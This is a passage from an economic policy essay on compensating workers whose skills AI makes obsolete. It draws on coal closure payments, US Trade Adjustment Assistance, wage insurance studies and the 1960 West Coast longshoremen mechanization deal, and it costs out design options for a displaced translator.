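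Some of the evidence supports the critics, because a plant that was due to close anyway is weak grounds for compensation. The government claimed no lost profits for the first unit RWE closed, at the end of 2020. The European Environmental Bureau, a federation of campaign groups, calculated that only three of 15 RWE units would close before they reached 46 years, the average age at which coal plants retire worldwide. Matthes (2020) noted in *Analyse von Kraftwerks-Stilllegungspfaden für das Lausitzer Revier* that the sale documents for the plants in LEAG's region had already listed closing dates for individual units.

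RWE's best evidence is the energy crisis, when old lignite plants became very profitable and RWE would surely have kept them open. But nobody foresaw those prices when the payment was agreed. As things stood in 2020, some units would probably have closed within a few years and others would have run for a decade or more, but the payment was a single sum that did not distinguish between them.

The hard-coal auctions seem to have had the opposite effect, drawing plants out of the market quickly. Companies knew that the maximum price would fall and that payment would end, so waiting would cost them money. Moral hazard therefore depends heavily on how a scheme treats people who delay.

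There is less evidence on workers. A 54-year-old German miner who moves to another industry gives up to five years of allowance, so the rules reward staying. Most miners may not have needed that incentive, since more than half of those in the Rhineland and the eastern region of Lusatia already retired before 58 under company schemes. The promise does not seem to have attracted many young people either, as the average age of lignite workers rose from 38 in 1992 to 46 in 2017.

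Subsidies to mines probably kept more people in coal than any payment for leaving did. Germany supported its uncompetitive hard-coal mines until the last one closed in 2018, and the parliament put the cost of the final twelve years at €38 billion. The subsidies spared miners from mass layoffs, but they also paid them to stay in an occupation with no future. In Britain, by contrast, miners had to leave their jobs to receive redundancy money.

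### What a translator could take from coal

A bridge to retirement would suit a 60-year-old translator who has lost their clients, and would be fairly simple to run because age is easy to verify. Denise would have to wait thirteen years to qualify. If the scheme required her to stay in translation until then, it would also discourage her from looking for better-paid work.

An announced end date would help wherever a government controls the timing. Haywood and colleagues estimated that closing Germany's lignite mines at once would cost miners €4.15 billion, while closing them in 2030 would cost €2.19 billion and in 2038 €1.45 billion. The loss shrinks because older miners retire and nobody replaces them. If Wisconsin decided to let AI diagnose from X-rays, it could announce the change ten years ahead. Radiologists near retirement would lose little, and students could choose another specialty.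 But no government has ordered an end to human translation, and Denise's agencies gave her no notice.

Regional aid would help translators less than miners. In 2017, 82 per cent of Germany's lignite miners worked in two regions, and the government has promised the coal regions up to €40 billion for railways, research institutes and new businesses. Translators live all over the country, often work from home and rarely make up a large share of any town's workforce. Regional aid could help a town that depends on a single call centre or claims-processing office.

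In return for its money, Germany also got RWE and LEAG to give up their lawsuits and agree to stop burning lignite on fixed dates. Denise has no plant to close and no strong lawsuit to give up.

A state that wanted to buy out radiologists before opening their work to AI could hold an auction. Each radiologist would name a price for giving up practice, and the state would accept the lowest bids. The winners would mostly be doctors about to retire, since they have the least income left to lose. This would reduce the number of radiologists cheaply, but the 45-year-old, who stands to lose about $4.5 million, would ask for too much and probably get nothing.

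## Payments to workers displaced by trade and machines

The longest-running example of paying workers for one specific cause of job loss is Trade Adjustment Assistance, a US federal programme that supported people who had lost their jobs to imports from 1962 to 2022. A scheme for workers displaced by AI would also first have to decide what caused each layoff. By contrast, employers on the West Coast docks paid workers directly for permission to bring in machines.

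### The bargain for freer trade

In 1962 President Kennedy asked Congress for the power to cut tariffs and proposed federal help for people hurt by foreign competition. He argued that they "should not be required to bear the full brunt of the impact". In effect, his plan added actual payment to the Kaldor–Hicks test, since taxpayers who gained from cheaper imports would compensate the workers who lost.

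No group of workers qualified until 1969, because they had to show that a tariff cut was the main cause of the imports and that the imports were the main cause of the layoff. The Trade Act of 1974 dropped the link to tariff cuts and required only that imports had "contributed importantly" to the loss of jobs.

The main benefit of Trade Adjustment Assistance was retraining. The government paid for courses of up to three years and extended workers' unemployment benefits while they trained. The Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (2014) gives the limit on this income support as 117 weeks, or 130 in some cases, compared with 26 weeks of ordinary unemployment benefit in most states. Median support was about $15,000 a year, plus $7,500 a year for training, according to Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018). From 2002, workers aged 50 or over could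 choose wage insurance instead.

Congress usually renewed the programme when it opened the country to more trade. According to Dunn, the last renewal, in 2015, was part of a compromise that gave President Obama faster approval of trade deals. When the 2015 law expired on 1 July 2022, supporters had no major trade deal to attach a renewal to. The Labor Department has been unable to approve any new group of workers since.

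About 1,925 workers at Electrolux in Tennessee had been approved for benefits but lost their right to them because they were still in their jobs when the programme's termination took effect. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program Impacts of Program Termination* (2025) reports that by March 2025 the department held 1,147 petitions, covering 192,296 workers, that it could not investigate. Members of Congress have introduced bills to revive the programme, and Dunn proposes a version for AI.

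### Proving that imports caused the layoff

A petition covered a whole plant or office, so workers did not each have to prove their case. Two workers, an employer, a union or a state official could file one. An investigator in Washington then asked the firm for confidential sales and production figures, using a subpoena if necessary. The petition succeeded if imports had taken the firm's sales, if the firm had moved the work abroad, or if it had lost business with another firm whose workers already qualified. Approval covered everyone the plant laid off from about a year before the petition until two years after the decision.

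Hyman reports that petitions for Trade Adjustment Assistance covered about 8.2 million workers between 1974 and 2016, and that roughly 63 per cent of those workers won approval. In the 2021 financial year the U.S. Department of Labor refused 217 of the 1,018 petitions it decided, according to its *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers Program* (2022). The refused petitions covered about 31,600 workers.

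Petitions took a median of 71 days to approve and 153 days to refuse. The pandemic had slowed investigations, but even in 2018, the fastest recent year, refusals took 83 days. A worker who petitioned on the day of the layoff and was refused 153 days later would have had only about four weeks left of the ordinary unemployment benefit that people live on while they wait.

Group petitions made it easier to determine why workers had lost their jobs, but investigators still disagreed. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, note that investigators needed considerable discretion to separate the effects of trade from those of automation at the same firm. Some approved petitions much more readily than others, so two groups of workers from similar plants could get different decisions because they had different investigators.

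An AI scheme would probably have more cases of this kind. Suppose Denise had worked on the staff of a translation agency. Under the 2015 rules, she would probably have qualified if the agency had moved its translation to Mexico, but not if it had bought AI software. If the agency had hired a Mexican firm that used AI to translate more cheaply, an investigator could have argued either way. Denise was actually a freelancer with no employer to name in a petition, so she would have received nothing in any of these cases.

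### Why few eligible workers took part

*Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012) estimated that between 25 and 45 per cent of eligible workers took part. Low take-up can be harmless when people need no help because they find good jobs quickly, but it is a warning sign when people with large losses stay away. David Autor and colleagues found that workers hurt by Chinese imports tended to turn to disability benefits instead of adjustment assistance.

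Some workers missed the programme. After it closed to new groups, states went back to already approved groups and enrolled 1,672 more people by September 2023. The U.S. Department of Labor noted that many had lost their jobs years earlier. Take-up also depended on state agency staff, who filed about four-fifths of all petitions. During the pandemic, states moved those staff to process unemployment claims, and petitions fell from 1,245 in 2020 to 731 in 2021. Some employers probably also blamed the virus for layoffs that imports had caused.

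Deadlines kept some displaced workers from receiving wage insurance. The first American version, in 2002, required people to find a new job within 26 weeks, and few received it. Take-up rose markedly after Congress relaxed the rules in 2009. A Canadian trial offered to cover 75 per cent of the fall in pay but required participants to find a full-time job within 26 weeks, and participants said they could not find one in time. Germany required workers to apply before they started the new job. When researchers told eligible Germans about the scheme, only slightly more of them used it.

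The programme was small because few people took part, but it was fairly expensive per participant. Between 2009 and 2022, it spent $9.2 billion on 341,311 workers, or about $27,000 each.

### Whether retraining raised earnings

Schochet and colleagues compared participants in 26 states with people who had claimed unemployment benefit but were not in the programme. Both groups had lost manufacturing jobs in the same areas in 2005 and 2006. The researchers matched them on details such as age, education and earlier pay, then followed them for four years.

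Participants received 49 weeks of training on average, while the comparison group received six, and 51 per cent of participants gained a qualification, compared with 21 per cent. In the fourth year, however, participants earned about $3,300 less than the comparison group and worked about the same number of weeks. The shortfall faded for younger participants but lasted for older ones. Income support did not fully replace the wages participants gave up while training.

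Matching can pair two workers who look the same on paper when only one has a job lined up. The one without an offer is more likely to sign up for a two-year course, so the comparison could make the programme look worse than it was. Schochet and colleagues therefore also compared participants with people who had used up their unemployment benefit. Participants were more likely than this group to be in work at the end of the four years, but earned no more. This comparison probably makes the programme look better than it was, because the comparison group leaves out everyone who found a job quickly.

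Hyman avoided the problem by using the investigators. Supervisors assigned petitions in a way that was close to random, so workers whose case went to a lenient investigator were otherwise much like those whose case went to a strict one. Any later difference in their earnings should come from the extra approvals. In its simplest form, the calculation is

effect of approval = difference in average earnings / difference in approval rate

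Suppose, with invented figures, that lenient investigators approve 80 per cent of petitions and strict ones 50 per cent. If workers with lenient investigators earn $15,000 more on average over ten years, approval raises a worker's earnings over that period by an average of $15,000 / 0.3, or $50,000.

Hyman studied the US Trade Adjustment Assistance programme using earnings records for about 300,000 workers. Those who trained gave up about $10,000 in wages during the course, but after ten years they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers who were not approved for the programme. A third of the gain came from higher wages and the rest from more time in work. The yearly gain shrank over time, and by the tenth year approved workers earned no more per year than the others. After counting the cost of training, income support and lost wages, the return was between 0 and 9.1 per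 cent a year.

The two evaluations conflict less than they seem to, since both found that workers lost income while they trained. Schochet and colleagues followed workers for only four years, and many of their trainees had finished their courses during the worst recession in decades. Hyman followed workers long enough to see the gains appear and then disappear. His investigator method also isolates the programme's effect more convincingly, but his results mainly describe workers from stand-alone manufacturing plants, many of them rural, and his sample omits Michigan, Ohio and Wisconsin.

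Hyman thinks the gains faded because the new skills became obsolete too. From 2001 to 2007, trainees' most common choices of occupation included computer operator, office clerk and transcribing-machine operator (someone who types up recorded speech). Many people who had lost jobs making men's clothing retrained as sewing-machine operators while clothing factories were moving abroad.

Schochet and colleagues found that only 37 per cent of people who had trained for an occupation were working in it. The share was above half for those who had trained as nurses or other health practitioners, factory workers or drivers, but about a third for those who had trained in office support. In 2021 the U.S. Department of Labor reported that 79 per cent of trainees had completed their courses and more than 72 per cent had gained a credential, both the highest figures in five years, but neither figure measures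 whether employers wanted the skill.

Training inside a firm offers some protection, since an employer who pays to train someone usually has a job to fill, but less than 1 per cent of participants trained this way.

### Topping up a lower wage

Wage insurance lets workers choose their new jobs. The American version paid half the difference between their old and new pay for up to two years, with a limit of $10,000. Someone who moved from a $50,000 job to a $40,000 one received $5,000 a year. People who earned more than $50,000 in the new job did not qualify.

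Hyman and colleagues used the age limit to measure the effect of wage insurance. People who lost a job at 49 were much like those who lost one at 51, but only the older group could claim straight away. Disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, which could pull older people out of work. To allow for this, they measured the change in outcomes at 50 among workers whose petitions had failed, who could not claim wage insurance at any age, and subtracted it.

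Hyman and colleagues had data on 76,500 workers. Those eligible for wage insurance were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years. Over four years they earned about $18,000 more, not counting the subsidy, while workers just too young to qualify earned $68,630 on average. Nearly all of the gain came from returning to work sooner. The subsidy makes a lower-paid job more attractive, so people search harder and accept offers earlier. The researchers found no sign that eligible workers ended up in worse jobs, but these workers were no more likely to move to a growing industry.

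Under the scheme, the average recipient claimed about $5,600, and the government gained more than it spent, through higher tax revenue and lower unemployment payments. Part of that saving came from avoiding the long income support that other participants could draw, so a government whose benefits end after 26 weeks would save less.

*Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021) follows 2,030 displaced workers in Virginia. Workers aged 50 to 54, 30 per cent of whom took wage insurance, were more likely to have a job in the first three years than those aged 45 to 49, who mostly took training, which takes longer to pay off. After that, the older group earned the same or slightly less. Wage insurance seems to get people back to work faster without leading to better-paid careers.

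It can also be good value for taxpayers while compensating workers very little. Denise would be five years too young for the American scheme. Suppose she were 50, lost a staff job paying $70,000 and took one paying $45,000. The scheme would pay her half the gap, or $12,500 a year, so she would reach its $10,000 limit in less than ten months. That $10,000 is under 3 per cent of her $372,000 in lost earnings. If her new job paid $55,000, she would get nothing.

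### When a whole occupation shrinks

When imports closed one plant, its workers could often find similar work at another, or train for a local occupation that was still hiring. Hyman found that in the areas with the highest unemployment, the programme made workers about 20 percentage points more likely to move to another region and 28 points more likely to change industry. Moving would help Denise much less, because agencies everywhere can buy the same software. Many former factory workers trained for office jobs, which are now among the most exposed to AI.

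Wage insurance may work less well if many more workers receive it. Fewer than 0.3 per cent of people making new unemployment claims were eligible for it, so employers had no reason to change the pay they offered. If millions of office workers received a subsidy, employers who hired many of them could offer lower wages and leave the government to cover part of the difference. Some subsidised workers would also take jobs that other people would have got. Bruno Crépon and colleagues found a similar effect in France, where they gave job-search help to different shares of young graduates in different areas. Part of the gain for those who received help came at the expense of those who did not.

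Hyman and colleagues found that wage insurance worked about as well in areas of high unemployment as elsewhere. They estimate that it pays for itself, but warn that this estimate applies only at a small scale. A government that used it to budget for a whole occupation could face a large bill.

### Buying the right to use machines

In the 1950s most cargo still crossed the docks in sacks, crates and bales, which gangs of dockworkers, known as longshoremen, lifted in slings. On the West Coast, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union had won rules that protected jobs by limiting the weight of each sling load and setting the size of gangs. Longshoremen could also insist on unloading some goods that arrived on pallets and restacking them before they went aboard.

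The leaders of the West Coast longshoremen's union expected machines to come anyway, so they decided to give up work rules while employers would still pay for the change. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) let employers change working methods, bring in machines and run a basic gang of nine men. In return, employers promised $5 million a year for five and a half years, on top of $1.5 million already in the fund. The total of $29 million came to about $2,900 for each of roughly 10,000 full-time men, or more than $30,000 in today's money.

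The fund paid for early retirement and lump sums, which reached $7,920 for a long-serving man who retired at 65. It also guaranteed full-time men 35 hours' pay a week if machines reduced their work. Like the trade programme, the guarantee depended on the cause of the loss and did not cover a fall in cargo from a weak economy. Employers knew their maximum cost in advance, since benefits would shrink if the fund ran short. They could also cut their payments by up to $13,650 for each day of a strike that broke the agreement.

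Trade boomed during the Vietnam War, so the rule about causes was never tested. According to FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, the fund had built up $13 million by 1966. The union voted to share most of it out as bonuses of $1,200 each, and the next contract dropped the 35-hour guarantee. Workers therefore lacked that protection when shipping containers then spread quickly. Mechanisation was a central issue in a strike that closed the West Coast ports for 134 days in 1971 and 1972, and the settlement brought back a weekly guarantee.

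Employers gained faster loading, and the registered men gained money, security and, according to Labor Arts, less dangerous work. Full-time registered dockworkers earned $243,000 on average in 2024, according to *Contract Highlights* from the Pacific Maritime Association, which represents the employers. That high pay is due in large part to the union's continuing control of the work, as well as to the 1960 deal.

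The agreement covered only men who were already "fully registered". Partly registered men, whom the hiring halls sent out after the others, and casual workers hired by the day had no share in the fund. Young men who would have joined the gangs a few years later lost that chance and received no payment. They were in much the same position as the graduate who cannot find her first translation job.

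The longshoremen could demand payment for accepting machines because employers needed their consent, but Denise's agencies did not need hers. Freelance translators who agreed among themselves to refuse post-editing work below a certain rate could break American antitrust law, which generally treats them as separate businesses fixing a price. Employees with a strong union are in a better position. So are radiologists while the law requires a doctor to sign a diagnosis, but they would have to strike a bargain before the legislature removes that requirement.

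## Choosing who qualifies, how much and in what form

Few workers can bargain for payment as the longshoremen did, so most would depend on rules that a legislature writes. The legislature would have to decide who qualifies, what event starts the payments, how large they are and what form they take. Depending on the rules, Denise could receive from nothing to $372,000.

### Who qualifies

A cause-based scheme pays only for losses from a named cause, such as AI, while a cause-blind scheme pays regardless of cause. A legislature could also publish a list of affected occupations, and workers in them would qualify without proving why they lost work.

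Marinescu's *Resilient by Design* (2025) makes the main academic case for tying eligibility to AI. Her AI Adjustment Insurance would give workers displaced by AI extended unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance. In response to policymakers' common worry that generous help discourages work, she argues that research generally finds limited effects, and that the worry matters less if jobs become scarce everywhere. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* (2025) adds that people can normally wait for their industry to recover, but someone whose whole line of work disappears needs longer and more expensive help to enter a new field.

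That is a good reason to help people for longer when their occupation has disappeared. But it applies equally to coal miners, so it doesn't justify making that help depend on whether AI was responsible.

Making aid depend on why workers lost their jobs can leave many without it, as the American trade programme showed. *Insuring America's Workers in a New Era of Offshoring* (Brainard, Warren and Litan, 2005) reports that investigators refused nearly half of the petitions for trade assistance in 2003, and that fewer than a quarter of the workers they approved received income support. Those investigators could at least consult import records. Someone investigating job losses from AI would have to judge whether a translation agency cut its staff because of new software, a lost client or both.

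An employer's statement would not be enough to establish whether AI caused a job loss. AI Frontiers proposes that firms using more AI should pay more into the fund, which would give employers a reason to deny that AI was involved. If employers paid nothing extra, they could blame AI as a favour to the workers they dismissed. *AI Disruption Plan* (Horwitz and Moller, 2026), written for the think tank Third Way, would limit wage insurance to pay lost through AI but gives no test for identifying those losses. If a legislature adopted this rule, longer waiting times and different decisions for similar offices would be signs that it was failing.

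A list of eligible occupations would spare workers from having to prove that AI caused their loss. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) offers a possible starting point. It scores 356 occupations, covering 95.9 per cent of American workers, on how well their members could cope with losing their jobs, using characteristics such as savings and age. Of the 37.1 million workers in the quarter most exposed to AI, 26.5 million were in occupations with an above-median ability to adapt. A list based on exposure alone would cover all 37.1 million, while one that also left out these more adaptable occupations would cover 10.6 million.

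Any such list is a forecast about whole occupations. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* points out that if Congress had believed predictions ten years ago that AI would replace radiologists, and had subsidised their wages or training, it would have sent money to a thriving profession. A list would also miss some people who do the listed work under another title. Officials could find Denise easily, because freelancers put a code for their type of business on their tax returns, but they would miss a translator whom a bank employs as a "compliance analyst". Signs of failure would include payments to occupations whose pay was rising and a sudden increase in people using listed job titles.

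The Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, prefers to help everyone who loses a job, whatever the reason. Its *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* (October 2026) calls for larger and longer unemployment benefits and wider eligibility. The institute warns that a separate AI programme would struggle to define who was eligible, would need substantial resources and would depend on Congress to keep renewing it. The trade programme closed to new groups because Congress did not renew it.

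Brainard and colleagues reached the same view in 2005. They observed that the jobs most vulnerable to offshoring were often also the easiest to automate, and that narrow targeting had kept people away from trade assistance. Their proposed wage insurance would cover anyone who was permanently displaced from a full-time job after at least two years with the employer and then took another full-time job. Officials could check most of this using employers' existing payroll records.

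A rule that ignores why people lost their jobs can still miss many of them if it runs through the existing unemployment system. According to Fortune (2026), nearly 75 per cent of unemployed Americans did not apply for benefits in 2022, and 55 per cent of those thought they were not eligible. *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, from the Washington research organisation Equitable Growth, notes that claims in 2026 have not risen along with unemployment. It attributes part of the problem to rules that tie benefits to past wages and an application process that many people find hard to complete.

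The largest gap for people in Denise's position is that the ordinary system usually excludes freelancers. The AI Frontiers proposal would require them to join and to pay contributions with their quarterly taxes. Officials could then compare the income on a freelancer's latest tax return with her average over the previous five years. They would have to audit some returns, because if a scheme paid half of any fall in income, a translator who hid $5,000 of earnings would collect an extra $2,500 and avoid tax on the hidden income.

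Trade assistance gives strong grounds for a rule that ignores why people lost their work. Extending the rule to freelancers would take more effort than repairing unemployment insurance for employees, but a scheme that didn't cover them would leave out Denise altogether.

### What starts the payments

Most schemes pay only after a layoff. This rule is easy to administer because employers report layoffs and both sides know the date. But it excludes a worker whose pay rate has halved and a graduate whom nobody hired. Employers can also avoid a formal layoff by cutting hours until people resign. A legislature could detect these gaps by comparing the number of claims with tax records of falling income.

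The alternative is an economy-wide measure, such as the unemployment rate. A Senate bill would let benefits last 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5 per cent (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). Horwitz and Moller also want support to expand automatically when layoffs rise sharply.

The pandemic shows why automatic rules help. New unemployment claims jumped from 211,000 a week to 6.6 million, according to the National Employment Law Project's *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* (2026). By then it was too late for the reforms that past commissions had recommended, so Congress added three temporary programmes during the crisis, including one for people whom ordinary unemployment insurance left out.

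Some proposals change the type of help as the index rises. The AI company Anthropic has suggested separate measures for unemployment of 5 per cent, 10 per cent and "unprecedented" levels, according to Gizmodo's *What Happens If AI Causes 25% Unemployment?*. The 5 per cent package includes wage insurance, training grants, investment accounts that the government opens for children at birth, and reform of occupational licensing. The licensing reform would help displaced workers enter new fields but could reduce the value of skills that licensing protects, such as the radiologist's. Marinescu would combine her insurance for displaced workers with a Digital Dividend, a small cash payment to everybody that the government could increase if jobs became permanently scarce.

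A national index suits these broad measures but is a poor trigger for compensating skill obsolescence, because an occupation could disappear without anyone receiving an extra week of benefit. If 80,000 translators all lost their work at once, unemployment would rise by 0.05 percentage points in a labour force of about 170 million. Raising the rate from 4.3 per cent, its level in mid-2026, to the Senate bill's 8.5 per cent would require about seven million more unemployed people.

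Private insurance could use an index as well. In *Robots-Took-Most-Jobs Insurance*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson proposes a fund of shares, bonds and property from around the world. The fund issues two certificates for each asset. Workers buy the one that becomes the asset if the share of people in the labour force falls from over 35 per cent to under 10 per cent within ten years, and investors buy the one that becomes the asset if that never happens.

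If investors thought the chance of a collapse was 2 per cent, certificates for $500,000 of assets would cost a worker roughly $10,000. Nobody has to investigate why a worker lost a job, and the assets are in place from the start, so payment doesn't depend on an insurer staying solvent. But the certificates would pay Denise nothing unless almost everyone else had stopped working too.

An index of average rates in each occupation would fit Denise's loss better. The government could start payments when an occupation's average had fallen by, say, 30 per cent over five years. Denise would qualify without being laid off, and the young graduate could too. But the main federal survey of occupational pay leaves out the self-employed, so it would miss most of the fall in translators' rates. The index would need a new survey, probably based on tax returns, which arrive a year late.

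### How much to pay

Most wage insurance schemes pay a share of the worker's lost wages, up to an annual cap, for a set number of years. The share and the cap together determine whether the money goes mainly to low or high earners. In the table, a cook moves from a $36,000 job to a $30,000 one, Denise loses a staff job at $70,000 and takes one at $45,000, and the radiologist's pay falls from $500,000 to $200,000.

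| Annual payment | Cook | Denise | Radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of the loss, up to $10,000 | $4,200 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 50% of the loss, up to $10,000 | $3,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 30% of the loss, up to $20,000 | $1,800 | $7,500 | $20,000 |

Brainard and colleagues recommended the middle row for two years, at a net cost they put at about $3.5 billion a year, or $25 for each American worker. Their estimates for 2003, when unemployment was high, ranged from $1.4 billion for one year of payments at 30 per cent with a $10,000 cap to $7 billion for two years at 70 per cent with a $20,000 cap. Their $10,000 cap would be about $17,000 in today's money, which would raise Denise's total from $20,000 to $25,000. In October 2026, Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* proposed a costed scheme for workers displaced by AI.

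When losses last as long as Denise's, the number of years covered matters more than the share covered. Covering her $25,000 gap in full for two years would cost $50,000. Covering half of it for ten years would cost $125,000 and leave her a reason to look for better-paid work. Brainard and colleagues chose two years because most learning in a new job happens early. They also wanted the two years to start after a limited number of weeks out of work, so anyone who took longer to find a job would receive less in total. That encourages people to search quickly but penalises the people who find it hardest to get hired.

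Age limits save money but can exclude the people with the most to lose. Horwitz and Moller propose an unspecified minimum age for wage insurance and use a 56-year-old as their example. Brainard and colleagues thought it counterproductive to exclude people under 50 and those earning more than $50,000 from the trade programme, because mid-career workers with valuable general skills stood to gain a lot from wage insurance.

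Sharp limits also distort the choices of workers near them. In the trade programme, a 50-year-old who used to earn $70,000 would have a first-year income of $60,000, including the subsidy, in a job paying $50,000, but only $51,000 in a job paying $51,000. A cluster of new jobs paying just under $50,000 would be a sign of this problem. A sliding scale avoids it. For example, a scheme might give one year of payments for every five years of age above 25, so that a 35-year-old would get two years, Denise four and a 55-year-old six.

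AI Frontiers proposes varying the amount and duration of benefits with a person's earnings, chances of finding work and need for retraining. Earnings are easy to check, but chances of finding work have to be predicted. If an official extends one translator's benefits because her prospects look poor, another translator who gets no extension will dispute that prediction. AI Frontiers also suggests that recipients who earn more than $400,000 a year within five years should repay some of the money. Few would earn that much, so the repayments would help the scheme's reputation more than its budget.

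A cut-off date matters most for schemes that refund training costs. It matters less for wage insurance that covers only people who have held a job, and only half of their loss for a few years. A single date treats someone who enrolled a week before it very differently from someone who enrolled a week after. A legislature acting in 2027 could instead refund the full unrecovered cost of courses that began before 2023, three-quarters for 2023, half for 2024, a quarter for 2025 and nothing after that. All of these dates would already have passed, so nobody could rush to enrol. If the young graduate started her $90,000 degree in 2024, she would receive $45,000.

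### What form the help takes

Cash lets workers choose how to spend it, but attaching conditions can backfire. In the early 2000s the Bush administration proposed accounts of $3,000 that unemployed people could spend on training or job counselling. Anyone who found work within 13 weeks could keep what was left, 60 per cent at once and the rest after six months in the job. The economists Christopher O'Leary and Randall Eberts, cited by Brainard and colleagues, predicted that people would skip useful training to keep more of the money, and that some would take poor jobs to get the first instalment.

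Wage insurance pays only people who find work. Brainard and colleagues see it partly as a training subsidy, because it makes it easier for someone entering a new field to accept a beginner's wage while she learns on the job. It would not help Denise if she could not find a job, or the young graduate, who has no earlier wage to compare with a new one.

How much people gain from cancelling student debt depends on how they paid for their training. If two classmates lose the same occupation, and one borrowed $60,000 while the other worked nights to avoid borrowing, only the borrower gains. Refunding the training costs they hadn't yet earned back would treat them alike, but officials would need records of fees from courses that ended twenty years ago.

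Training is the hardest form to choose well, because someone has to guess which skills will keep their value. Niskanen Center's *We must diversify our workforce bets* recommends funding many kinds of retraining instead of making one large bet. An earlier proposal by Litan, described in Brookings' *How to adjust to automation*, would give everyone access to training loans throughout their working lives, with repayments that depend on later income. People who earned more would repay more than they had borrowed, up to a limit, to cover the losses on loans to people who earned less.

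Suppose Denise borrows $20,000 for a course and agrees to repay 10 per cent of any income above $45,000. If the course leads to a job at $55,000, she repays $1,000 a year and, if the loan is interest-free, clears it by the age of 65. If she goes on earning $45,000, she repays nothing. The loan would protect her from paying for a second degree that didn't raise her income, but it would not compensate her for the first.

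Displaced employees may also lose their health insurance, which can cost more than a course. The economist Edwards (2026) suggests enrolling people in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, when they apply for unemployment benefits. She argues that working-age adults without disabilities are cheap to cover. This would do little for Denise, a freelancer who already buys her own insurance, but it would matter to a staff translator with children.

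A bridge to retirement would pay a 60-year-old translator until her pension starts. At $30,000 a year for five years, it would cost $150,000, more than most other forms of compensation. A sharp rise in dismissals just above the qualifying age would show that employers were using the scheme to get rid of older staff.

Phase-ins are useful where a government controls the timing. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) calls measures that buy time "brakes". If Wisconsin gave courts and interpreters five years' notice before allowing AI to replace them, Denise would keep her $10,800 a year from the courthouse until she was 50. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, that income is worth about $49,000, slightly more than a refund of her unrecovered training costs. Ten years' notice before AI could diagnose without a doctor would cut the radiologist's loss from about $4.5 million to $1.9 million.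 The treasury would pay no compensation in either case, but the county would keep paying interpreters and patients would wait longer for cheaper scans.

How well payments work can depend on who delivers them. *Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) proposes that unions and similar organisations should run unemployment funds alongside the states' own. A worker who lost a job could choose a certified union fund, and the state would transfer enough money to pay the benefits. The fund would also arrange retraining and help its members find work, and it could charge for additional services. Hertel-Fernandez hopes this would strengthen unions, whose membership has fallen from about a third of workers in the 1950s to a tenth. People might be more likely to claim from an organisation they know, and take-up would show fairly quickly whether they did. Because the money is tied to payroll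 contributions, however, freelancers would need a separate arrangement, perhaps through a translators' association.

### What Denise would receive

The table applies six designs to Denise and to the young graduate who never found work as a translator. It assumes that Denise still owes $3,000 on her student loan and that the graduate owes $60,000. The ten-year scheme covers half the gap in pay, up to $15,000 a year, and accepts freelancers.

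| Design | Denise | Share of her $372,000 loss | Young graduate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full lost earnings | $372,000 | 100% | $578,000, if officials assume a salary for her |
| Wage insurance as Brainard and colleagues proposed | $20,000 if an employer had laid her off, nothing as a freelancer | 5% or 0% | $0 |
| Wage insurance for ten years | $125,000, worth $107,000 today | 29% | $0 |
| Refund of unrecovered training costs | $45,000 | 12% | $90,000, or $45,000 on the sliding scale |
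| Cancelling student debt | $3,000 | 1% | $60,000 |
| A year of income support while retraining | $31,200 | 8% | $42,000 with no other income |

Full payment is the only design that covers Denise's whole loss, but it gives the graduate more than half a million dollars for a career she never started.

The two-year scheme has the opposite weakness, because a $20,000 payment would cover only about a twentieth of what Denise stands to lose. It would get her through the first months of a new job, which is roughly what Brainard and colleagues intended, but presenting it as compensation for her lost skill would mislead her.

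Over ten years, wage insurance gives her a larger sum and still rewards her for taking a better-paid job. If she earns $45,000, the scheme adds $12,500, for a total of $57,500. If she finds a job at $55,000, it adds $7,500, for a total of $62,500, so she keeps half of the raise. The payments would end when she turned 55, with ten years of work still ahead of her. Some people might also put off looking for better work until the payments ran out, which would show up as a jump in earnings in the eleventh year.

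Refunding training costs would help the graduate, whom every version of wage insurance leaves out. But it pays more to people who took expensive courses. A colleague with a second master's degree would get more than Denise for the same fall in income.

Combining the refund with ten years of wage insurance would bring Denise $152,000 in today's value, 41 per cent of her loss. The two payments overlap, because part of her lost income is the return she expected on her degree. A legislature could subtract the refund from the wage insurance, which would cut her total to $107,000 but leave the graduate's refund unchanged. That version seems the fairest in the table, because it pays people with long careers for part of their lost income and still refunds part of what people without careers spent on their degrees.

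### A budget for one million displaced workers

Nobody knows how many workers AI will displace, so any budget has to start from an assumed number. The first column below is based on one million people permanently losing their occupation within a single year. The second is based on ten million, and on the assumption that work is harder to find when so many people are looking at once.

| Assumption | One million | Ten million |
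|---|---|---|
| Pay before displacement | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Share who find other work | 90% | 75% |
| Pay in the new job | $45,000 | $39,000 |
| Share of eligible people who claim | 60% | 80% |
| Unrecovered training costs per person | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Extra income support per person, at $2,600 a month | 6 months | 12 months |
| Working years left | 20 | 20 |

The shares of workers who find work are close to those in the slow and fast versions of Levy Yeyati's simulation. The 25 per cent fall in pay is close to the average loss that displaced workers in Pennsylvania still had after five years, and the 35 per cent fall is close to the figure for Pittsburgh during the recession. The other figures are guesses. Claims would probably rise with mass displacement, because more people would have heard of the scheme.

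For the first column, wage insurance pays each claimant half of a $15,000 gap for two years:

1,000,000 × 0.9 × 0.6 × $7,500 × 2 = $8.1 billion

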